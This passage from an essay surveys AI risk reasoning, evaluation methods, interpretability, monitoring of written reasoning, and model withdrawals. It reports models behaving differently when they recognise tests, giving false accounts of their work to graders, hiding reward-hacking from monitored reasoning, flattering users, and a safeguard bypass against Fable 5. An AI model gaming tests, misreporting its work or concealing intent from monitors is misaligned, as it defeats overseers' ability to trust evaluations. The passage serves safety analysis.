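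Histories of how societies coped have a similar gap. The Norse settlements in Greenland died out in the 15th century, and nobody there left an account of what went wrong. Archaeologists can recover part of what happened, and failures like the cod collapse are well documented because the rest of Canada survived to hold inquiries. But no one would be left to document human extinction, so no record that anyone consults will ever include it.

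In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people therefore underestimate the rate of catastrophes that could kill all observers, such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes. In one of their examples, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life survives only one eruption in ten. Imagine 100 such planets. In one period, 50 have an eruption, and life survives on five of those. Observers therefore remain on 55 planets, only five of which had an eruption. The survivors see a rate of 1 in 11, but the true rate is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

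Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but not the conclusion. The survivors also know that they survived, which would be very unlikely if eruptions were common. The table compares two possible eruption rates for survivors who look back over 11 periods and find one eruption.

| | True rate 1 in 2 | True rate 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
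| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

The middle row favours the higher rate, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed, but the first row favours the lower rate far more strongly. The combined evidence is about 72 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 11, which is what the survivors observed. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the same record but is in no danger from Earth's volcanoes. The Martian can treat Earth's long survival as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare, and people on Earth have the same evidence.

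Thomas's argument is convincing for a hazard with a steady rate, although the theory behind it is still disputed. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) note in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that conclusions about life elsewhere can depend on which group of observers people assign themselves to, and they propose a method meant to avoid this.

Technology's clean record is weak evidence of safety whether Thomas or Ćirković and colleagues are right. If Thomas is right, the record is as informative as any other sample of its size, but very few technologies could have ended humanity, so the sample is very small. It is even less informative if Ćirković and colleagues are right.

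### Cowen and Alexander

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Cowen compares AI to fire, the printing press and fossil fuels. Nobody foresaw the effects of those earlier technologies, and Cowen thinks people were right to go ahead with fire and the press anyway. Printing helped cause religious wars and spread the writings of Hitler and Mao, but it also made the scientific revolution possible, and Cowen would accept it again "in a heartbeat".

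Cowen's attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also suspects that long arguments about the future make people too pessimistic, because they can easily describe how everything might be destroyed but cannot describe in advance how millions of people will adapt. This reasoning applies Hayek's point about scattered knowledge to forecasting.

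Cowen's case is strongest as an argument about choices. He believes that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so preserving it was not an option. Refusing AI would then mean facing the upheaval without the benefits, which might include help against other threats to humanity. It could also let China take the lead. Cowen supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. Read this way, the history of fire and printing gives people a reason to distrust detailed predictions of doom and to ask for better ones before they give up something valuable, but it does not prove that AI is safe.

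In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects that being unable to predict an outcome is no reason to expect a good one. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what would happen, and nobody would find that reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everyone, would not make the risk 1%, because the items on the list need not be equally likely.

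Alexander also considers whether Cowen could be relying on a low base rate. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But Alexander can also count about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent human-like species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. People on the forum LessWrong call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Choosing between the classes requires an argument, and Alexander says Cowen has not given one.

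Alexander is right about the logic, but his rule of assigning a 50% probability under total ignorance has the same flaw as the list of a hundred alien motives. Both answers depend on how one divides the possibilities. His species example is also weak statistical evidence, since some of those species may have evolved into their successors instead of being wiped out by them. But it is good enough to show that base rates can conflict, which is all he uses it for.

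The reply does little to weaken Cowen's claim that staying put was not an option. That claim may be true, but it doesn't mean society has to go ahead at full speed. Biologists restricted recombinant DNA research until they had tested its dangers, and governments on both sides of the Cold War joined the Montreal Protocol. Cowen could fairly answer that neither case involved a race for something as valuable as AI.

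### How far the choice of class moves the estimate

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zachary Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the risk that AI more capable than people would cause human extinction by 2070. The starting estimate ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes one chooses and how one combines them. These are his figures for a 50-year period, for three of the classes and for all of them together.

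| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Past inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.032% |

By the arithmetic mean, the species class gives a risk more than a thousand times as high as the class of known threats. The method of averaging also changes the overall figure more than a hundredfold. An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest numbers, while a geometric mean gives equal weight to each order of magnitude. For risks of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is about 0.1%. Someone who thinks one of the two figures is correct, but has no idea which, should use the arithmetic mean, while someone who sees them as two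 noisy measurements of the same risk has reason to prefer the geometric mean.

The choice of which cases to count within a class also changes the estimate, even when the underlying events are the same. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only case counted, the figure is 50%. Seven other species of great ape have caused no known extinctions, and averaging over all eight gives about 6%. Averaging over some 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

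No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff's estimate of the risk from inventions depends entirely on the Jeffreys prior and the number of cases. He estimates the chance of extinction in the first ten years after a threatening invention at 4.5% when he counts about ten broad categories of invention, and 0.5% when he counts about 90 separate inventions. He regards estimates based on inventions as something like an upper limit.

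Freitas-Groff thinks the exercise is useful despite the spread, because some classes are more plausible than others and the comparison shows which assumptions people need for a high or low estimate. Most of his classes do not support a risk of extinction above 50%, but several support one that is too large to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, are more sceptical of all such numbers. Their objection applies equally to confident estimates of nearly zero and of 33%.

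### What makes one class better than another

A good reference class groups cases by the features that caused their outcomes. Suppose officials want to know whether a foreign species released to control a pest will do serious harm. If the species is a predator with a broad diet, like the rosy wolf snail, the record of similar predators is a much better guide than the fairly reassuring record of all such releases.

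The class of past inventions is a good guide to AI if the conditions that kept those inventions manageable still hold, such as people being able to notice and correct errors in time. A printing press needs somebody to run it, and a fire spreads without anticipating what firefighters will do. The class of more capable species fits better if AI systems come to pursue their own aims and can out-plan the people in charge of them. That match would still be imperfect, because mammoths had no chance to design and test the humans who hunted them.

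Choosing cases by their causes leaves few to count. Three cases without a catastrophe still leave an upper bound of 63% on the chance of one, so we learn almost nothing from counting them. A forecast about advanced AI therefore has to rely mainly on evidence about the systems themselves, and most of that evidence comes from testing them.

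## Whether testing can replace understanding for AI

AI developers already put new models through something like a drug trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes tests of whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, break into computers or speed up AI research. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, ran its own tests. These tests don't require knowing how the network produces its answers. If society can learn as much about AI from them as doctors learn about lithium from trials, the lack of an explanation matters much less.

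### Drug trials and AI evaluations compared

| | Drug trial | AI evaluation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What testers sample | Patients with one condition | Tasks, from a range nobody can list |
| What counts as harm | Deaths and injuries | Dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, often in simulations |
| Number of trials | Up to thousands of people | Up to millions of runs |
| The product after release | The same molecule | A new version within months |
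| Match between test and use | Good for patients like those in the trial | Uncertain, and models sometimes recognise a test |

The investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) could define exactly the population they sampled, as people who had survived a heart attack and had extra heartbeats. An evaluator of general-purpose AI can't define the tasks to sample in the same way, because nobody knows everything people will ask a model to do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model had designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before it went on sale. Few people planning tests a year earlier would have included those tasks.

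Deaths are easy to count, but evaluators must not let the harms people fear most from AI happen, so they measure substitutes, such as how well a model does in a simulated break-in. Heart specialists also relied on a substitute when they judged flecainide by how well it suppressed irregular heartbeats.

It is also often unclear what result would count as failing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each of these documents at length, complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic collects a lot of data on biological risk, finds the new model somewhat more capable than the last one, and decides that it has not crossed the next threshold, without making clear what number would have crossed it. He agrees with that decision and thinks most such decisions are good. But the method may not catch a larger increase in capability.

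Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a gradual change. If every release is 15% better than the last at something dangerous, no single step looks alarming, but the ability doubles in five releases. CAST, by contrast, compared its drugs with a placebo, which stayed the same throughout.

### What AI testers can do that doctors cannot

In other respects, AI testers are much better off than doctors. A doctor can never see how the same patient, at the same moment, would have done without the drug, so randomised trials compare groups instead. A tester can save a model's state just before a decision, run it a thousand times, then change one sentence in the instructions and run it a thousand more. Every copy of a given version is also identical, whereas patients differ in ways that can hide a danger.

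Developers can also log everything a model reads and writes when it runs on their own servers, whereas regulators probably never hear of most serious drug reactions. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by safety researchers at Google DeepMind, draws on 50,000 randomly chosen, anonymised prompts from people using Google's models. The researchers had other AI systems search the responses for unwanted behaviour. Many of the flagged cases were probably false alarms, but a drug company has no comparable random sample of how patients use its products. The researchers also traced Gemini's safety properties to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from worked examples.

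Testers can also look for failures deliberately. Biologists in the 1970s ran worst-case experiments on recombinant DNA under containment, and AI testers can use thousands of copies of a model to search for situations in which another copy misbehaves.

The numbers are impressive at first sight. By the rule of three, a million test runs without a failure put the failure rate below 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. A trial would need a million patients to say as much about a drug. But this holds only if the tests resemble actual use. Suppose that a share *s* of what people do with the model is of a kind the tests never covered. In the worst case the model fails every time there, so after *n* clean tests the upper bound on the overall failure rate is

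(1 − *s*) × 3/*n* + *s*.

If *s* is 1%, the bound is just over 1%, and another billion tests of the same kind would hardly lower it. The worst case is too pessimistic, since a model that behaves well on familiar tasks will usually behave well on similar ones. But how far its good behaviour carries over depends on the model, and more tests of familiar tasks cannot show that.

### Reading a model from the inside

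Interpretability research tries to answer such questions by examining a network's internal activity. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. The model might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

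To find out, the researchers built a simplified stand-in for the network out of "features", patterns of activity that each tend to occur with one recognisable idea. In the stand-in, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to activate features for Austin. This sequence was only a hypothesis about the real model, so they tested it on that model. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California instead, the model answered Sacramento.

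That experiment shows understanding in Brunnermeier's sense, for a very narrow question. The researchers correctly predicted what an intervention would do. But the method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful accounts left out much of what the network was computing. They also studied single short answers, while an agent may work for days.

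Asking the model would not have been a good substitute. In the same research, a model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Chater and Myers's advice to cross-examine an AI as one would a person therefore has limits, even when nothing suggests deceit.

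By late 2026 developers were using internal readings in pre-release safety audits. An Anthropic audit of Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards for vetted users, looked for evidence that the model was treating a situation as a test, including when it had not written that down. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's suspicion of being tested to a particular choice.

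Researchers can sometimes detect a specific state inside a model and link it to the model's behavior. But they cannot yet certify that a model has no dangerous aims, because searching for known states gives weak evidence about states nobody thought to look for.

Some philosophers doubt that neural networks can ever be fully explained. Demichelis argues in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024) that any useful explanation must leave things out, as a map does, so people will only ever have partial interpretations of these networks. That is probably right, but doctors also managed with partial explanations.

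Demichelis's own example shows why even partial understanding is useful. An image classifier can learn to identify wolves by the snow behind them if every wolf in its training photos stood in snow. It will then pass any test that uses similar photos, however many. A tool that marks which parts of a picture the answer depended on can reveal the mistake immediately.

### A product that keeps changing

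Experience with aspirin stayed useful because the drug did not change. Anthropic released its AI model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so Fable 5.1 was the latest version for 69 days. In the trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx, the added danger became apparent only after about 18 months of treatment. If a harm took that long to show up in an AI model, the developer might already have replaced it with a newer one.

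Neighbouring versions of an AI model can behave quite differently, although evidence about one is still informative about the next and old tests can be rerun quickly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that in one test environment run by an independent researcher, Fable 5.1 took improper shortcuts in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%, and it describes this work as tentative. The change was an improvement, but nobody could have known that from testing 5.1.

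An AI product also includes safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company adjusted these safeguards for Fable 5.1, so a tester has to recheck both the safeguards and the model.

AI has something like the reporting of side effects. In the September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The company deserves credit for the revision, which also means that the earlier rating was more confident than the evidence justified.

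### Tests that the model recognises

Doctors running a drug trial usually don't tell patients whether they are getting the drug or a placebo, because people who know may behave or feel differently. Unlike a drug, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The direction and size of that effect matter more than the 43%. Anthropic asks its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested, and a model that did so could recognise every test without making the results less valid.

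There is some early evidence that Fable 5.2 behaves differently when it is told it is being tested. When peralice told it this, its rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while the same statement hardly affected Fable 5.1. An evaluator who saw only the lower figure would have underestimated the problem by a factor of about five. The result comes from a single environment and a few days' work, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

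In the worst case, the model would have misbehaved at its usual rate in the 43% of transcripts where it suspected a test, but held back every time. The remaining 57% would still show the usual rate, so the true rate would be about 1.75 times the measured one. Evaluators could tolerate an error of that size. But this assumes the recognised tests are a random selection, and they may not be. Nobody can stage a real catastrophe, so tests of the most dangerous behaviour are often the least lifelike, and a model may recognise those most easily.

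*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. peralice likewise saw almost no cheating by Fable 5.2 in most test environments. In a few runs, though, automated graders had flagged cheating, and the model's description of its solution made the graders look mistaken. The code showed that the description was false. The progress is probably real, but anyone measuring it has to check a model's description of its work against the work itself.

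### The penalty that hid the problem

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose many contributors include researchers at the leading AI companies, recommended reading this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It called this opportunity "fragile" and acknowledged that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. Written reasoning is still an unusually good error signal because it can reveal a problem before it causes harm.

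*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google that damaged this signal. During training, a model earns reward for completing tasks, and it may find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. Google penalised such shortcuts, but in one training run it mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), including that the run was small and not part of any product.

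| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Talk of shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. If the signs in the solutions are a fair count of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to about 46. Google also did a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty very likely caused the drop in mentions.

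This can happen without the model scheming. Training makes behaviour that earns more reward more common. Attempts that took a shortcut without mentioning it avoided the penalty, so training favoured them, much as streptomycin favoured the bacteria it could not kill. OpenAI researchers had reported a similar result in 2025, when a model they penalised for thinking about cheating learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

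Flecainide also improved a measurement while making the outcome worse. But extra heartbeats had always been a poor guide to flecainide's benefits, whereas the Google model's written reasoning was a fairly good guide until the penalty acted on it. Even then, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. An error signal is most trustworthy when nothing in training rewards making it look better. Dragan and Popa cited the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

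Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that the difficulty goes beyond written reasoning. Suppose breaking a rule earns a model extra reward *g*, and a monitor catches it with probability *p* and deducts a penalty *F*. On average, breaking the rule pays whenever

*g* > *pF*.

If the penalty is ten times the gain, breaking the rule brings a net gain on average when the monitor catches fewer than one violation in ten. A better monitor raises the chance of detection, but training can also favour whatever lowers it again. In that case, more training could make a model less safe. This analysis of incentives does not measure how often that happens, and the recent fall in cheating suggests that training can also have the opposite effect.

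It is uncertain whether written reasoning will remain useful for monitoring AI models, and OpenAI's findings are mixed. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) found that leading models had little ability to shape their reasoning text on request, which suggests they would struggle to disguise it. Eight months later, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that some kinds of training can increase this control. Better base models can also do more reasoning without writing anything down. The researchers used imperfect indirect measures, but they expect models to become harder to monitor in this way as they grow more capable.

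There were already signs of this. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers said OpenAI's Astra model reasoned less in visible text. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over its reasoning all along. Nobody knew, because no test for it existed when the model came out.

Developers may not need to understand every part of a network to anticipate such problems. Doctors needed only an account of selection to keep streptomycin useful. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) attempts something similar for AI by measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. Apollo says qualitative arguments still dominate this subject. With a reliable account of these pressures, developers could tell which error signals they can trust after the next round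 of training, which they cannot learn from any amount of testing on the current model.

### Approval in stages

Medicine exposes people to a new drug gradually, and AI companies have begun to do something similar voluntarily. Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government, first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers and planned to widen access. Everyone else got Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards.

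A licensing system modelled on drug approval would go further by setting the required result for each stage in advance and having someone other than the seller decide whether the model had met it. The histories of flecainide and Vioxx support both changes, because people with a commercial interest helped choose the wrong endpoint for flecainide and explained away a warning about Vioxx. Setting a required result would also answer Mowshowitz's complaint.

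However, Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that approval works less well when regulators cannot easily define the product or the harms. A regulator would have to decide whether a model is still the approved product after it gets new safeguards or a customer connects it to new tools. If every change required full approval, companies might finish testing a version only after they had built its replacement. Exempting small changes could let many of them add up to a large change without full approval. A sensible rule might require full testing only when a model's abilities or permitted uses change by more than a set amount, though somebody would have to measure the change.

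Small stages can also miss rare problems, as small trials do. Approval before sale relies on the product doing little harm until people buy it. A drug waiting for approval can sit in a locked cabinet, but developers have to run an AI model to test it. The incidents that led Anthropic to revise its risk rating happened during testing.

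## Whether AI errors can be noticed and undone in time

A company can withdraw a faulty AI model far faster than Merck withdrew Vioxx, provided the model runs on the company's servers. OpenAI did so in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

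OpenAI released the update on a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday its staff could see that it was misbehaving, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing before release. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' reactions, which were a poor guide because people often like agreeable answers. In this update, OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, which it thinks probably made the flattery worse.

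The fault became clear within three days of the update's public release, because flattery is easy to spot when a familiar program suddenly starts doing it. An update that made medical advice slightly worse could have lasted much longer. Restoring the old version did nothing for anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, and because Anthropic could not reliably check nationalities right away, it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped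 at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order.

| | GPT-4o update | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 24–25 April 2025 | 9 June 2026 |
| Decision to withdraw | 28 April | 12 June |
| Time from release to full withdrawal | About five days | About three days |
| What users could fall back on | The previous GPT-4o | Anthropic's other models |
| Outcome | OpenAI kept the previous version | Access restored by 1 July, Mythos 5 only for some US organisations |

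The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor problem. In the company's own tests, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, although it says government researchers also considered its safeguards very strong. It then trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often.

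So the episode is good evidence that a government can stop a hosted model within hours, but weak evidence that it can tell when it should. The speed also depended on legal power. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

Both withdrawals were easier because users had something to go back to. The error message that Willison received recommended another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. But going back works only if the older model lacks the fault. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) warns that errors could compound when developers train new models on the output of earlier ones. If a fault had passed through several generations this way, the last version without it might be too old to be useful.

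### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can later remove the file from its website but cannot delete other people's copies, just as manufacturers could not recover CFCs that had already leaked from refrigerators. Someone running a copy can also leave out the filters that a company would put around a model it hosts.

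In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. If a new closed model proved dangerously good at breaking into computers, a government could withdraw it overnight, but people could probably download something similar within months. That delay would still give companies and public agencies some time to repair their software.

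In the case of Fable 5, there may have been no gap. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes model weights, was among the models that reproduced the exploit code. Withdrawing Fable 5 could not have kept that ability from anyone willing to use Kimi.

Downloadable models do have one advantage when things go wrong, because nobody can suddenly take them away. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep working if a supplier fails or a government orders a service to close. This matters more as people come to depend on AI.

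### When an off switch is an illusion

Suppose a trading firm's AI system is set to buy $100 million of shares and then sell $100 million of futures contracts to protect against a fall in prices. If a regulator switches the system off after the purchase but before the sale, the firm is unprotected, and a 5% fall in prices costs it $5 million. Its lenders may then demand more collateral. The firm sells shares to raise the money, which lowers prices further and can put other firms in the same position. The automated traders that would normally buy those shares have been switched off too.

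Brunnermeier has this kind of spiral in mind when he calls the off switch for AI trading partly an illusion. Automated traders already supply most of the market's liquidity (its ready supply of buyers and sellers), and human traders could not replace them at short notice. A regulator might therefore have a working switch but be unable to use it without doing too much harm. The circuit breaker in the Flash Crash avoided this problem because the programs could return after five seconds.

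Brunnermeier proposes dividing the market in advance. One trading venue would handle slow, simple orders, and another would handle the fast orders that AI systems dominate. If the AI venue malfunctioned, the regulator could close it and let essential trading move to the slow venue. People would also trade on the slow venue in normal times, so they would not lose the skill.

The drawback is that each venue would have fewer buyers and sellers than a single market. Traders tend to prefer the busier venue, so the slow one might shrink until it was too small to help in a crisis. Brunnermeier leaves open how to keep the slow venue running without giving up too much liquidity.

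The same problem can arise outside finance. People who navigate by satellite stop buying maps and forget how to read them. When the power failed in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card payments stopped and only cash worked. Several central banks keep emergency supplies of cash for such failures. Brunnermeier proposes that they also test for the failure or abrupt disappearance of a widely used AI model. Banks would have to show that they could switch to a rival model or an older one and keep essential services running. The June order was a mild version of this test because it removed only two models, which customers had been using for just three days.

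Brunnermeier presents all this as preparation for an extreme scenario and expects AI's benefits to finance to outweigh its risks. But the argument shows that Collingridge's dilemma also applies to off switches, which are least disruptive to use while few people depend on the system. Kolt and colleagues make a similar point about harms that spread from one system to another, comparing these harms to a disease that border closures can stop only early on.

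### How fast the models are changing

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people. Their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same.

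METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reports that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning either. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers go faster.

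There is similar evidence from outside Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. That is compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025.

Faster progress makes any fixed delay more harmful. Suppose a regulator needs a year to write a rule for today's models. If progress is twice as fast as before, then by the time the rule takes effect, models will have advanced as much as they used to in two years. With METR's lowest figure, they will have advanced as much as they used to in about 13 months, and with its highest, nearly three years.

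But METR's figure can't be used in the delay rule, because it measures progress on tasks and the rule needs the growth rate of a particular harm. Suppose, for example, that weekly losses from a new kind of automated fraud double every month. If the criminals use a hosted model, the company can cut them off, and in the five days OpenAI needed, weekly losses would grow by only about 12%. If they use a downloaded model, banks have to keep adjusting their checks as they learn of new losses. Under the delay rule, that can work only if the whole delay is under about six weeks, and Casella's safety margin would reduce that limit to about a week.

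Noticing a change can take much longer than that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later.

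Anthropic's safety policy also defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued on 6 November that the company seemed to have reached that threshold already. In a securities filing reported that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" it. The threshold led to a public warning, but only after the models had kept improving for months.

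### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a fast-improving technology changes society slowly, because companies have to build products around it, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, and they are especially careful where mistakes are dangerous. In their original essay, they looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also described a program for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures make hospitals cautious, which leaves time to correct errors before they spread.

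In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan apply this argument mainly to jobs and the economy. They acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. They rely on resilience against attackers, much as Wildavsky did, and their main example is computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders benefited because they used the same tools and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest limiting biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

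Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect this to be painless. When computer worms first appeared, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. They argue against relying on restrictions because restrictions depend on a single chokepoint and can gain only a few months, since downloadable models are so close behind the leading ones.

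They are particularly wary of "extraordinary" measures, which act on predicted harm, burden people who have not caused it, or skip the normal policymaking process. The June order against Anthropic fits this description fairly well. The company knew of no harmful use of the bypass, the burden fell on the developer and its customers, and the order took effect immediately and gave no details of the security concern.

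In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to the original essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argues that the least cautious users set the pace. Hospitals may have rejected the sepsis program, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, often without their hospital having decided to adopt it. The group expects AI companies to matter most, because they are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and can put a new model to work at once. Slow adoption elsewhere would then do little to slow AI's improvement.

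Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered part of this by arguing that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so faster research need not mean faster harm. But an AI company that uses a model to write code and run experiments is also deploying it, and an error there could affect the next model before any customer sees it.

The economic evidence from 2026 mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Their essay cites average economic growth, US unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. The Fable 5 episode also supports their doubts about restricting one model when others can do the same thing.

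METR's findings support the AI Futures Project's view, because they show AI speeding up work where the group most expected it. Access can also spread quickly. Three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, though being able to use a model is very different from depending on it. Slow adoption therefore gives hospitals and offices time to correct errors, but it protects AI companies much less from errors in their own research.

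### Proposals to slow the pace

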